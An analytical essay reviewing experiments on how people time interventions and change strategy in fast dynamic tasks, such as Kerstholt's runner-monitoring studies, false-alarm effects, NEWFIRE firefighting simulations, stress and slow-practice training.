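In the first experiment, participants began asking for information at the same fitness level at every speed, which Kerstholt puts at roughly 55. Taking three readings and giving a treatment from that level leaves 85 seconds to spare at the slowest speed, 30 at the middle one and 2.5 at the fastest. An average participant could therefore have saved every runner, though barely at the fastest speed. Participants lost more than a fifth of the runners, which means that many attempts began later than average or took longer, and the fastest speed left almost no time for either.

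With money at stake, participants did begin earlier when the runner declined faster, but not early enough, and they saved no more runners than the first group. One reason may be that they chose the slower, exact measurement about half the time, compared with about a third in the first experiment, which used up some of the time they had gained.

Most collapses happened because participants intervened too late. In the second experiment, late starts accounted for every collapse at the two slower speeds and 89 per cent at the fastest. In the first experiment the figures were 67, 90 and 65 per cent, from the slowest speed to the fastest. The remaining collapses at the fastest speed happened because participants checked too early. Starting early helps only if the signs of trouble can already be detected, and the runner could give a useful answer about how she felt only once her fitness had dropped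 below about 60. Some participants asked while it was still high and were reassured, and the runner then collapsed.

### What the late starts cost

The table uses Kerstholt's prices to calculate what each strategy was worth. It assumes that the measurements are exact, the doses are correct, and the cautious participant takes the third reading soon enough.

| Fall in fitness per second | Cautious: readings at 75, 50 and 25 | Patient: no readings until 25 |
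|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −0.17 guilders | +0.50 guilders |
| 1 point | −0.17 guilders | −0.33 guilders |
| 2 points | −0.17 guilders | −1.83 guilders |

At the fastest speed, participants averaged −1.18 guilders. Kerstholt concludes that they took too many risks and should have started earlier. That is probably right, but the comparison is not entirely clear-cut, because a cautious participant who insisted on taking the third reading at 25 would have lost one runner in every nine declines and averaged −1.00, hardly better than the real participants.

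Lost runners also explain only part of the shortfall. Participants averaged −1.18 guilders per decline, 1.01 less than the cautious strategy's −0.17. They lost the runner in 24 per cent of real declines, or 8 per cent of all declines. Each loss cost 5 guilders and a missed reward of 2.50, which comes to 0.60 guilders per decline. The remaining 0.41 must have gone on extra readings and wrong doses, assuming that Kerstholt's average includes the harmless declines, as the comparison requires. Participants would then have spent about 1.40 guilders per decline on readings and dose penalties, while the cautious strategy spends only 1.00 on readings.

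Waiting risks a late start, but it should at least save money on readings. These participants seem to have started late and still bought plenty of readings. The likely reason is that harmless declines reversed at a fitness of 48 on average, so most were still going at 55. By then, participants had used nearly half the available time, but they had not waited long enough to avoid many unnecessary readings.

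### When most alarms are false

If people wait to avoid investigating harmless declines, they should wait longer when more declines are harmless. Kerstholt tested this in the February 1994 experiment, in which 25, 50 or 75 per cent of declines were false alarms and the thirty students knew the exact odds. The declines lasted between 8.3 and 25 seconds. False alarms always ended at a fitness of 50 for half of the students, but could end anywhere between 100 and 0 for the other half.

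Students who expected more false alarms waited longer. They also lost more of the runners who were really ill: 10 per cent when a quarter of declines were false alarms, 17 per cent when half were, and 31 per cent when three quarters were. Losses also rose with the speed of the decline, from 10 per cent in the slowest to 29 per cent in the fastest.

Waiting longer when false alarms were more common could be a sensible way to save money. But the students also took longer to get from a question to a treatment, and their treatments fitted the symptoms less well, neither of which saves money. Kerstholt suggests that the students were bored and put in less effort. If so, false alarms make people start later and then work more slowly and carelessly in the time that remains.

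Research on warning systems has found a similar pattern, often called the cry-wolf effect. The useful measure here is the share of alarms that are true, or positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms).

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. If one event in a thousand is dangerous, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are true. The same arithmetic applies to alerts about AI agents.

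In an experiment reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants did a tracking task and earned bonuses for responding quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. Their strategies were close to optimal for the rewards offered, so a slow response to an alarm is not always a mistake.

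People can also ignore alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, who used an alarm in a quality-control task while doing other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most people left a considerable number unanswered. They ignored far fewer when they could check each alarm against other data, even when checking took more effort, although the amount of other work they had still made a difference. However, there may not be enough time to check alarms in a fast system.

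The effect of false alarms on speed does not seem limited to the runner task. *Fault management in supervisory control* reports a ship-control experiment in which 39 maritime students took longer to solve problems when some of the disturbances were false alarms. Their maritime training makes the result somewhat more relevant to working crews, though they were still students in a simulation.

### Misjudged speed or accepted risk

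People controlling fast systems may intervene too late because they overestimate how much time they have. Or they may understand the danger and accept it because they have an incentive to wait.

Several results support the explanation that people wait because they accept the risk. They wait longer when more alarms are false, as they should if they are weighing costs. In Kerstholt's 1996 experiment, participants began diagnosing soon after a decline started when information costs were low, and waited longer when they were high. The 50-guilder prize in the first 1992 experiment also rewarded some gambling, because participants could save time by not investigating harmless declines. But the prize cannot justify extreme patience at the fastest speed, where waiting that long loses every sick runner.

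Accepting some risk does not explain why speed had so little effect on when people started. In the false-alarm experiment, students waited for about the same share of the available time in fast and slow declines. Because fitness fell in a straight line, they started at about the same fitness in both. Available time shrank by two thirds between the slowest and fastest declines, but the time from a question to a treatment only halved, from 9.2 seconds to 4.5, so keeping the same chance of success would have meant starting at a higher fitness in fast declines. Students knew the exact odds of a false alarm, so ignorance of the odds does not explain why they didn't start earlier.

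Kerstholt's own view changed. In the 1994 report, Kerstholt attributed the timing to a rational trade-off between costs and risks, partly because students began to intervene at the same level whether false alarms ended at 50 or at an unpredictable level. Kerstholt concluded that they were not simply waiting for the level at which they would know whether the alarm was false. But students who weighed costs and risks carefully should have responded to the difference. Suppose half of all declines are false alarms. If these always end at 50, a runner who is still declining below 50 is certainly ill. If they can end anywhere, half of them are still going at 50, and the chance that the runner is ill has risen only from 50 to 67 per cent. Waiting is worth much less in the second case, yet students waited just as long. The result fits a habit of starting at a familiar level at least as well as it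 fits a calculation, but it is weak evidence for either because there were only about five students in each combination of conditions.

In the version published in 1995, Kerstholt compared the students with a mathematical model of the best strategy, which was to adjust the amount of intervention to time pressure. The students adjusted it to the false-alarm rate instead, and Kerstholt judged them less adaptive than research on static tasks would suggest. This is the best evidence that they had not worked out which risks were worth taking.

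People may also neglect time more generally. In another ship-control study, *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, participants could stabilise new faults to gain time to diagnose them, but they tended to carry on with the fault they were already working on. Stabilising a system is one of the few ways to increase available time, and an operator keeping track of time would be expected to use it.

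Crossing the road poses a similar problem. A car 32 metres away takes 4.6 seconds to arrive at 25 kilometres an hour and half that at 50, so distance, a level-based trigger, is a poor guide to when to cross. *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* reports that pedestrians accept shorter time gaps when cars are going faster. Some researchers think this is because pedestrians rely on distance, while others think they misjudge the time to arrival.

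Pedestrians tend to accept a given time gap more readily when the car is faster, which can be a reasonable response to poor information. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, trained a computer model to cross a virtual road by trial and error. They gave it noisy vision like a person's and an aversion to objects that rapidly grow larger as they approach. The model learned the same tendency that 20 people had shown in a virtual-reality experiment. This match shows that a person can look biased while making good use of what they can see, though it does not prove that pedestrians reason this way.

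This explanation works less well for the runner. The 1992 graph contained random noise with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so participants could not judge the speed at once. But by the time fitness had fallen from 100 to 55, the drop was about seven times the standard deviation, and participants should have been able to see that the runner was declining quickly. They seem to have had more trouble using this information to start earlier, which requires comparing the time left with the time they would need.

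On balance, the incentives explain why people wait, and why they wait longer when false alarms are common, but not why they wait until nearly the same level at every speed. The more likely reason for that failure is that they misjudge the time needed or give it too little thought.

This conclusion is less certain because neither group in 1992 saw how much money they were making or losing, either during practice or in the experiment itself. Kerstholt left this feedback out deliberately, to study time pressure rather than learning, and accepts that participants could hardly have been expected to find the most profitable strategy without it. They could see a runner collapse, but not whether the readings they had saved were worth the loss. A simple test would be to display the seconds remaining beside the graph. People who had misjudged the time would then start earlier, while those who had knowingly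 accepted the risk would have little reason to change.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. A student who sees three speeds in one afternoon has little chance to learn that a fast decline calls for an earlier start, while an experienced operator may know this well. But operators can also learn to wait too long if they have seen hundreds of harmless alarms and no real emergency.

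## How people change strategy when events outrun deliberation

An operator who has started late, or whose system is too fast, has to save time. They can work faster, look at less information, rely on simpler rules or commit all their resources at once. If they expect trouble, they can also prepare so that they have less to decide later.

### Working faster

A person can choose more quickly by taking in information faster or by settling for less of it. Psychologists separate the two with models of evidence accumulation, in which evidence for each option builds up at some rate and the person picks the first option to reach a threshold.

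Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, studied 99 people playing an online game. They fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the player chooses. In each round, players had 20 choices to earn as much as possible from four keys, which paid out random amounts with different averages. In some rounds players could take as long as they liked. In others they had 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing if they were late. Under the time limit, evidence built up faster and players chose at a lower threshold.

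Time pressure reduced participants' average earnings by 0.19 on the study's scale. For comparison, increasing the variance of the payoffs tenfold, without changing their averages, reduced earnings by 0.24.

Working faster fails first when most of the delay comes from something other than the person. Participants in the runner task sped up much less than the runner's decline did, and a fire chief has even less to gain from speeding up. If deciding takes 20 seconds and the crew's journey takes 40, deciding twice as fast cuts the total time only from 60 seconds to 50.

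### Looking at less

Wu and colleagues designed their game mainly to study exploration, which means trying an option to find out what it is worth. With unlimited time, players briefly favoured the keys they knew least about, most strongly around the third choice, then settled on the keys that seemed to give the highest rewards. Under the 400-millisecond limit, this exploratory phase almost disappeared. The odds of pressing the same key again were also about 1.4 times as high, and whether players repeated a choice depended less on the reward it had just given.

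Players responded more slowly when they chose a key they were uncertain about, and faster when they expected a high reward. This suggests that they changed strategy under the 400-millisecond limit because thinking about uncertainty takes time. Wu and colleagues describe the change as potentially "resource-rational", meaning that it makes good use of limited thinking time.

That reading is plausible but not well established. Under the time limit, players who still gave more weight to uncertain keys tended to earn more, which suggests that the others explored less than they should have. But some people may be quick enough to explore in 400 milliseconds, and the rest may have been right not to try.

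The game favored repeated choices because each key kept the same average payoff throughout a round. In a dynamic task, however, the best action changes as the system does. A fire chief who keeps sending units to the same flank because it worked a minute ago may miss a change in the wind, and can't discover it without some exploration.

### Simpler rules and recognition

People in a hurry also change the kind of information they rely on. Fraser-Mackenzie and Dror (2011), in *Dynamic reasoning and time pressure*, asked 46 people to make investment decisions at four levels of time pressure. Each decision came with analytical information and a cue from experience that either agreed with the analysis or contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the pressure rose, and people followed the experiential cues more at high pressure than at the other levels. Following these cues saves time, but it leads to mistakes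 when they contradict the analysis.

Experience can supply an expert with a course of action as well as a cue. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire, about unusual incidents that demanded expertise. They examined 156 decision points and found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in less than 12 per cent. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it.

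Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Fredholm (1999), in *Emergency Management as Co-ordinated Cognitive Modelling on Different Time-scales*, gives a clear account of its steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation, and the recognition brings to mind a way of dealing with it.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that action.
3. If it seems likely to work, the commander acts. If not, the commander considers another action in the same way, and goes on until one seems good enough.

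The central claim of Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* is that experience lets people produce a plausible option first, which saves time. If thinking an option through takes 10 seconds, comparing four takes 40, but a commander whose first option is good can act after 10.

The interviews are good evidence that commanders describe their decisions this way, but weaker evidence about the effect of time pressure. They included no matching set of unhurried decisions, and experts may rely on recognition even when they have plenty of time. People may also forget a comparison that took two seconds. The percentages do not show whether the first option was good.

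Recognition fails when a situation looks typical but is not. When the first distress call came from the ferry *Estonia* in 1994, nobody in the rescue centres imagined that a ship with about a thousand people on board could disappear in less than half an hour. The rescuers first thought the ship had a leak, and the first helicopter took a pump. More than 800 people died. Fredholm uses the case to show how late disaster management can start, but it also fits Klein's model well. The pump was a sensible response to a leak, and the rescuers learned only step by step that they were dealing with something else.

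People need to know a range of typical cases before they can recognize a problem instead of diagnosing it. The students in Kerstholt's experiments had no such experience, which may be another reason so many kept diagnosing first under time pressure.

### Sending everything at once

Participants in the fire simulation NEWFIRE use a rule that requires very little knowledge. In Berndt Brehmer's early experiments, participants quickly learned to send many units as soon as a fire appeared. They could have been deliberately allowing for the time constant, since a fire grows while the units travel, or applying the same rule to every fire. Brehmer and Nahlinder tested which explanation was right in two experiments, comparing nearby fires that one unit could put out with distant fires that needed four.

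In the second experiment, which gave a clearer answer, forty students each went through 20 trials and had to leave their eight units in place until a fire broke out. With practice, the average number of units they sent in the first ten seconds rose from 1.6 to 2.5. But they sent as many to the fires that needed one unit as to the fires that needed four. The final average happens to equal the average of one and four, so the students were right on average but sent too many units to the first kind of fire and too few to the second.

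The students who lost the least forest sent more units in the first ten seconds, to small and large fires alike. They were no better than the other students at telling the fires apart.

However, ten seconds is a short time for judging how many units a student intends to send. In a later version of the task, the researchers assumed that each mouse command takes 2.5 seconds. At that rate, a student could send at most four units in the first ten seconds, or only two if each of the two clicks needed to move a unit counts as a command. Some students may have sent more units to the large fires afterwards. If so, the measure understates their response to large fires, though this cannot explain why they sent more units than needed to small ones. The best performers may also have been quicker with the mouse.

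The rule makes sense because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. An unnecessary unit costs a little, while sending too few units can lose control of the fire. If c is the cost of an unnecessary response, L the loss from an inadequate one and p the chance that the fire is large, the larger response is better on average when

p > c ÷ (c + L).

If losing control of a fire is nine times as bad as a wasted journey, a chief should send the larger force whenever the chance of needing it is above 10 per cent. Because that threshold is so low, a chief who cannot judge the fire precisely has little reason to try.

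Brehmer and Elg call this rule "better safe than sorry" in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*. They gave 46 students a simplified task with fires that needed either one unit or two. The students made only the first move. During practice, the program told them whether it was the best one, and after a mistake they had to watch the correct solution. One group practised on 60 fires, 80 per cent of which needed two units, while for the other group 80 per cent needed one. Both groups then faced 30 fires, half of each kind, without feedback.

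| Practice | Sent two units when two were needed | Sent two units when one was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit fires | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-unit fires | 73% | 16% |

Both groups could tell small fires from large ones to some extent. Averaged across the two groups, students sent too many units to 32.5 per cent of the small fires and too few to 17.5 per cent of the large ones, which fits a preference for safety.

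But the preference was not consistent. Students who had practised mostly on one-unit fires made the dangerous mistake 27 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the safe one. Brehmer and Elg conclude that their results do not support the idea that people gamble on whatever has been most frequent. The table suggests, however, that frequency mattered a good deal and that caution had an additional effect.

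Nothing in the task rewarded the students' caution. The program counted an extra unit as a mistake, just like a missing one, and everyone received the same payment. The students may have brought the rule from ordinary life, where using too much water on a fire is rarely a disaster.

### Where the massive response fails

A fire chief who sends every unit to the first fire has none left for a second. Brehmer and Nahlinder included some trials in which another fire started 70 to 100 seconds after the first, partly to discourage students from committing all eight units. Sending every unit at once is therefore safest when emergencies come one at a time.

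A massive response also requires enough resources. Bjurström and Bakken describe a tipping point in Brehmer's work on crises, when a crisis begins to demand more resources than are available. Before that point, crews can attack a fire directly and by routine. After it, direct attack no longer works, and the chief has to act indirectly, for instance by clearing flammable material ahead of the fire or calling in crews from elsewhere. Those crews take the longest to arrive, at the time when the need is greatest. A massive response is an attempt to control the fire before the tipping point, and a chief who keeps sending single units to the flames after that point is wasting them.

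Brehmer found in 1989 that dead time and delayed reports cause more trouble than time constants. Bjurström and Bakken list poor handling of long feedback delays as a general finding of early microworld research.

A large first response should also help with dead time, since it can absorb some of the extra spread. The difficulty probably comes with the next decision. A chief who does not know that orders take a minute to start may think the first order has failed and give a different one, and each change can restart the delay. A chief who responds massively does not have to calculate how fast the fire will grow, but still has to work out which earlier orders have yet to take effect.

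### Preparing before trouble starts

In Brehmer and Nahlinder's first experiment, ten students completed 28 trials each. The first fire always started 40 seconds into the trial, and the students could move their units before then. On average they gave 15 commands in that time. Moving a unit takes two commands, so they repositioned almost all eight units.

Preparation reduces the time required to respond to a fire because the chief does some of the work when no fire is burning. Units took 20 seconds to cross a square, so a unit waiting two squares from a fire arrived a minute earlier than one waiting five squares away. Preparation also reduces the need for judgement. If some unit is always close, the chief does not have to estimate how far a distant fire will have spread by the time a unit reaches it.

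The students' preparation was far from perfect. They sent an average of 3.2 units to fires that needed one and 4.2 to fires that needed four. They lost one square in each nearby fire, the best possible result for units starting at the base. They lost 5.7 squares in the distant fires, although correct orders from the base would have limited the loss to four. All the test fires started on the diagonals of the map, so one unit placed well out along each diagonal could have reached any of them. Brehmer and Nahlinder think the students had trouble with space as well as time, because they sent enough units but not to the squares the fire was spreading to.

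Yet they lost the base in only 0.7 per cent of trials, while the students in the second experiment, who could not prepare, lost it in 11 per cent. Brehmer and Nahlinder take this difference as evidence that advance placement works much better than responding without preparation, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 40 |
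| Trials per student | 28 | 20 |
| Units could move before the fire | yes | no |
| Time for a unit to cross one square | 20 s | 10 s |
| Trials with two fires | 25% | 35% |
| Running costs shown on the screen | no | yes |
| Trials in which students lost the base | 2 of 280 | 84 of 800 |
| Score for a lost base | left out | 324 squares |
| Average loss by the end | 2 squares | 38 or 34 squares |

The most important difference here is speed. The second simulation updated every 10 seconds instead of every 20, so everything in it seems to have happened twice as fast. Brehmer and Nahlinder say that, in their experience, this pace is not too demanding. They may be right, but students who had to respond from the base also had to do so at double speed, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two handicaps. The displayed costs may also have encouraged some students to send fewer units.

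The second experiment had a larger share of the difficult two-fire trials than the first, 35 per cent against 25, and this accounts for some of its losses. The paper gives the first experiment's share as 43 per cent, which would make its better results more impressive, but it also states that only seven of that experiment's 28 trials had two fires. The higher figure seems to count all twelve filler trials, five of which had a single fire.

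Brehmer and Nahlinder give the average loss in the last block of the second experiment as 38 squares in their results and 34 in their discussion, and do not explain the difference. Either figure mostly reflects the scoring. Each lost base counted as the whole map of 324 squares, so the 84 bases lost in 800 trials add 34 squares to the average by themselves. In the first experiment, the researchers left out the two trials in which students lost the base. Scoring those trials the same way would have raised the average loss over all 28 trials by 2.3 squares.

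The loss of the base is the better measure, and a fifteenfold difference is probably too large for the confounds to explain completely. But it is unknown how much of the difference comes from preparation. A direct test would let half the students move their units early and keep everything else the same.

Preparation works only when people know roughly what kind of trouble to expect and have time beforehand, and it uses resources even when nothing happens. Brehmer and Elg note that many cities in the United States accept this and require fire stations close enough for a crew to reach any burning house within a set number of minutes. People can set limits on an AI agent in advance for much the same reason. Fredholm observes that emergency planners often fail to imagine the worst cases, and that real emergencies rarely develop as the plan assumes. A detailed plan may not help in an emergency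 it wasn't written for, whereas a well-placed fire station still helps when the fire is unusual.

### Letting the people nearest decide

A team can also save time by leaving decisions to the people closest to the problem. In a hierarchy, reports travel up to a leader and orders travel down. If each takes 15 seconds, a fire that crosses a square every 20 seconds has advanced a square and a half before anyone acts, even if the leader decides instantly. In a fully connected team, where every member can communicate with every other, the nearest person can act at once, but two people may go to the same fire.

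Brehmer's 1998 chapter in *Co-operative process management* compares how time pressure affects fully connected and hierarchical teams. Brehmer and Nahlinder cite it for the finding that people have difficulty predicting how a fire will spread. Both kinds of team have this difficulty, but a leader working from old reports has to predict further ahead.

In later work, Brehmer firmly favored delegation. Bjurström and Bakken report that simulated firefighters repeatedly did better without a commander than when they had to follow one's orders, but they give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. *Command style and team performance in dynamic decision making tasks* describes a less radical arrangement. In a simulated forest fire, a leader and two subordinates did markedly better when the leader had to communicate intentions instead of orders for specific actions. The workload was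 more even, and the subordinates could use what they knew about their own part of the fire. The experiment compared command styles, so it does not show whether the advantage grows when the fire spreads faster.

Delegation still leaves someone to do the long-term planning. Fredholm argues that people at the scene work in seconds and minutes while someone else has to think in hours, and that emergency management often fails because this longer-term thinking reaches the people who need it too late. In a training exercise based on a major train accident, the commanding fire officer became absorbed in the immediate problems of the damaged area, made decisions minute by minute and set up a staff late. Nobody formed a long-term strategy for the whole rescue. A team without a commander would need another way to plan that far ahead.

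### Adaptation or loss of control

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed four modes of control, ranging from careful planning to panic. People tend to shift towards the panic end as they feel they have less time, and can shift back when the pressure eases.

| Mode | How the person chooses the next action | A fire chief in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | looks well ahead and weighs longer-term goals | holds units back in case of a second fire |
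| Tactical | follows a known rule or procedure | sends a standard force to every fire |
| Opportunistic | reacts to whatever stands out at the moment | sends a unit to each new red square |
| Scrambled | chooses almost at random | moves units back and forth without a plan |

Fredholm's fire officer fits the opportunistic mode closely, but one exercise doesn't show that shortage of time caused the mode, or that people pass through the modes in order. The modes are also hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A student who sends every unit to the first red square could be following a rule or just reacting. The massive response in NEWFIRE looks more like a rule, because students used it more as they gained practice, and those who used it most lost the least forest.

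By that standard, the massive response is an adaptation, because it gives a better result in the time available than a careful estimate, which most students could not have made. Brehmer and Nahlinder did not specify how many extra units it was worth sending to save a square, so it is impossible to tell whether the students sent too many, but they were clearly right to risk sending too many rather than too few.

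Other changes under time pressure are harder to justify. Kerstholt and Pieters found that participants with the shortest time limit asked more often about a symptom that was almost uninformative. Wu and colleagues found that players under a time limit were more likely to repeat a choice that had just given a poor reward. In both cases people's actions depended less on the information available to them, which is the first sign that they are losing control.

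Stress may add to the problem. For *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tested 42 people, mostly students, on two days. On one day, participants gave a speech applying for their dream job and did mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive "experts" in lab coats. On the other, they did an easier version with nobody watching. After each session they made 72 packing decisions. For each decision, they saw eight items with different weights and values and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

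The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose level of the stress hormone cortisol clearly rose. A cortisol response one standard deviation larger was associated with accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower. The difference was 4.5 points on decisions where participants used the full 40 seconds and 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero, on decisions they finished sooner. Stress therefore seems to have reduced accuracy mostly or only when participants ran out of time.

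But everyone had 40 seconds for each decision, so the experiment did not vary time pressure. Participants ran out of time on more than a third of the decisions, presumably the ones they found hardest, so stress may have made difficult decisions worse whether or not participants felt hurried. Doroc and colleagues also looked for the combined effect only after noticing a pattern in the data, and they had not registered the study in advance. Doroc (2026) reports in *Stressed and rushed?* that the team is now trying to replicate the finding.

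When stressed participants ran out of time, they answered "no" more often. Doroc reports that accuracy on reachable targets fell from 83 to 57 per cent when stress and time pressure were combined, though running out of time reduced accuracy even without stress. Answering "no" is a reasonable default, because someone who has searched for 40 seconds without success has some evidence that there is nothing to find.

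Accuracy on all the decisions that ran out of time was more than 5 points lower on the stressful day. If participants had only changed their default, more correct answers on the impossible targets should have offset at least some of the mistakes on the others. Stressed participants probably also searched less well. Eye tracking tentatively supports this, since they looked at more of the items but spent less time on each.

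A 1993 naval experiment found something similar in teams whose subordinates passed information to a leader, who had to identify radar contacts and decide how to respond. The teams did worse under greater stress, and *Cognitive limitations in coordination in hierarchical information processing structures* attributes this to a reduced ability to tell one type of contact from another. A fire chief can treat small and large fires alike because the same response will put out both, but a naval commander has no single response that is safe whether the contact is an attacker or an airliner.

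## Learning to control a fast system

Training can reduce the time people need to recognise a problem and choose an action. In experiments with the water plant, people learned more by practising slowly than by practising at full speed. Practice has limits at any speed, however, since it did not lead Kerstholt's students to a better strategy.

### Acting and learning at the same time

Lerch and colleagues attribute the advantage of slow practice to the limits of working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information during a task. Someone running the water plant uses it to compare tanks, keep track of free pumps and decide what to do next. Learning uses the same capacity, because the person has to reflect on how earlier decisions affected the system. A fast task may take up all of this capacity and leave none for learning.

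A rough calculation shows how much speed could reduce the time available for learning. Participants in Gonzalez's 2005 experiment made about 44 decisions per trial, which is one every 11 seconds in an 8-minute trial and one every 33 seconds in a 24-minute trial. If each decision takes 4 seconds to carry out, the fast group has 7 seconds per decision for everything else, including learning, while the slow group has 29. Over 96 minutes of practice, the fast group would spend about 35 minutes carrying out decisions and the slow group about 12.

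### Learning from stored instances

According to instance-based learning theory, people who have capacity to spare learn mostly by storing particular cases, called instances. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) set out the theory in full in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. An instance consists of a situation, a decision and a measure of how well the decision worked. In the water plant, the situation might be a half-full tank with two minutes to its deadline, and the decision might be to start its pump. In *Training for Emergencies*, Gonzalez and Brunstein (2009) give the example of a health worker who remembers a patient's pulse and breathing, how urgent the case seemed and what happened to the patient.

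The theory describes each decision as a cycle:

1. The person compares the present situation with stored instances.
2. If some are similar enough, the person combines their results to estimate how well an action would work. If none are, the person uses a general rule.
3. The person evaluates further actions in the same way until time runs out or there seems no need to continue, and then takes the best one.
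4. The result raises or lowers the value of the instance in memory.

Lerch and colleagues proposed a computer model of this process. Each stored instance has an activation, A, which rises with use and fades with time. The model subtracts a penalty for each way in which the instance differs from the present situation:

match score = A − P × (sum of the differences).

The model retrieves the instance with the highest score, if that score exceeds a threshold. For example, if the penalty P is 2, a recently used instance with an activation of 1.0 and differences totalling 0.4 scores 0.2. An older one with an activation of 0.6 and differences of only 0.1 scores 0.4, so the model retrieves the older one.

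The theory suggests how a beginner could build the range of typical cases that Klein's fire commanders seemed to draw on. It also predicts that slow practice will help, because a person with more time per decision can evaluate more actions and so store more varied instances. But the theory is incomplete, and Gonzalez (2023) acknowledges that parts of it remain vague.

### Four slow trials against twelve fast ones

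Lerch and colleagues tested the effect of practice speed on 33 people, who each came in on five consecutive days and received $50. On the first two days, participants took tests of verbal and spatial working memory, and the Raven test, which measures reasoning by asking people to complete visual patterns. They then spent 48 minutes a day on the water plant for three days.

| Group | First two days on the task | Third day | Practice trials before the third day |
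|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | six 8-minute trials a day | six 8-minute trials | 12 |
| Slow | two 24-minute trials a day | six 8-minute trials | 4 |

The two groups did about equally well on the first day. The slow group then improved more, even though it had a third as many practice trials and faced triple the speed on the last day. Slow practice mainly helped people with low Raven scores, who improved greatly with it but learned little from fast practice. High scorers did better overall, and the speed of practice made little difference to them.

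Low scorers in the slow group started out worse than low scorers in the fast group, so some of their improvement may have been catching up. The first-day averages covered six trials for the fast group and only two for the slow group, so the fast group's average included more practice. With 33 people divided by both speed and score, each subgroup had only about eight members.

The evidence for working memory is also indirect. When the researchers analysed spatial working memory and Raven scores together, only the Raven score predicted performance or changed the effect of practice speed. *Learning and Cognitive Modeling in Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (Lerch, 2002) accordingly describes the people harmed by time pressure as low in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The results fit the idea that learning needs spare mental capacity, but they don't show that working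 memory is the capacity that runs short.

To find out what participants had learned, Lerch and colleagues compared every decision with standard scheduling rules. One rule is to pump the tank with the least slack, given its deadline and the amount of water in it. They scored each decision as

fit = 1 − (slack of chosen tank − lowest slack) ÷ (highest slack − lowest slack),

so 1 means that the person followed the rule perfectly and 0 means that they chose the worst tank by that rule. People followed the rules less closely as they gained practice, and the drop was larger in the slow group. Low scorers who practised fast, the group that learned least, followed the slack rule more closely over time. This is what instance-based learning predicts, since people should rely less on general rules as they store more cases.

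Lerch and colleagues also report that people lost less water when they followed the rule less consistently. But the coefficient they give is positive, which by their own convention means that people lost more. Either the coefficient is missing a minus sign or the reported direction is wrong, so this finding is weak evidence.

A more serious limitation is that water arrived at the same times and places in every trial. Participants may have learned that schedule, which would also lead them away from general rules. The experiment therefore shows that slow practice can prepare people for a faster version of the same events, but not that it prepares them for an emergency they have never seen.

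### Slow practice with extra tasks

Gonzalez's *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games* describes a 2004 experiment with the same schedule. Thirty-three students completed either 18 fast trials over three days, or four slow trials followed by six fast ones. The students who practised slowly did better on the last day. Gonzalez's advice, "slow is fast", is to have people practise slowly when training them to work under time pressure.

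The 2005 experiment had 51 students and added the third group, which practised at the slow pace with extra tasks. All three groups then did six fast trials without extra tasks. Gonzalez measured the share of the water that participants pumped out in time. A program that assigned pumps at random but never left one idle pumped out 83 per cent. Participants averaged 84 per cent during practice and 88 per cent on the last day, so skill could change the score only within a narrow range.

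Only the slow group without extra tasks improved significantly. The slow group with extra tasks had the same pace and the same four practice trials, but did no better than the fast group. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it suggests that slow practice helps only when people have attention to spare.

Low scorers again seemed to gain most from slow practice. "Low" is relative, since the average Raven score was 53.6 out of 60 and nobody scored below 45. Within the slow group, Gonzalez reports a significant link between reasoning scores and improvement, but the statistic (F = 3.79) is below the usual threshold of about 4.45. The comparison across all three groups is stronger, though it's unclear how well the pattern would hold among people with a wider range of abilities.

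These three reports may not be independent. Judging by Gonzalez's statistics, the slow and fast groups in the 2005 study had 33 people in total, the same number as in the 1999 and 2004 studies, and followed the same schedule. Some participants could appear in more than one report, although Gonzalez calls the 2004 study "different but related". All three reports also come from the same university and use versions of the same task. The advantage of slow practice is therefore less well established than three positive results would suggest.

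### Slowing a causal system

A slower system may not be easier to understand, even if slow practice leaves more room for learning. Davis, Bramley and Rehder found in *The Paradox of Time in Dynamic Causal Systems* (2020) that slowing a system corrected one kind of mistake but led to more mistakes overall.

Participants saw three sliders that moved by themselves and influenced one another through hidden links. They could drag any slider and watch how the others responded. At each update, a slider moved according to the formula

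change = ω × (target − present value) + random noise.

A slider's target depends on the sliders that influence it. If X is the only cause of Y, Y moves towards the value of X, or towards its negative if the link is inverted. The number ω sets how quickly Y moves.

Davis and colleagues slowed the system either by halving ω from 0.1 to 0.05 or by updating the sliders every 300 milliseconds instead of every 100. When X affects Y and Y affects Z, people often conclude that X also affects Z directly. Davis and colleagues hoped that slowing the system would correct this mistake, because people should then be able to see that Z responds later than Y.

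The researchers recruited 205 people and analysed 169, leaving out those who usually answered before touching a slider. Each participant had 45 seconds to study each of 25 systems and judged whether each of six possible links was regular, inverted or absent. They were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Both ways of slowing the system made people less likely to add the false direct link but also reduced overall accuracy.

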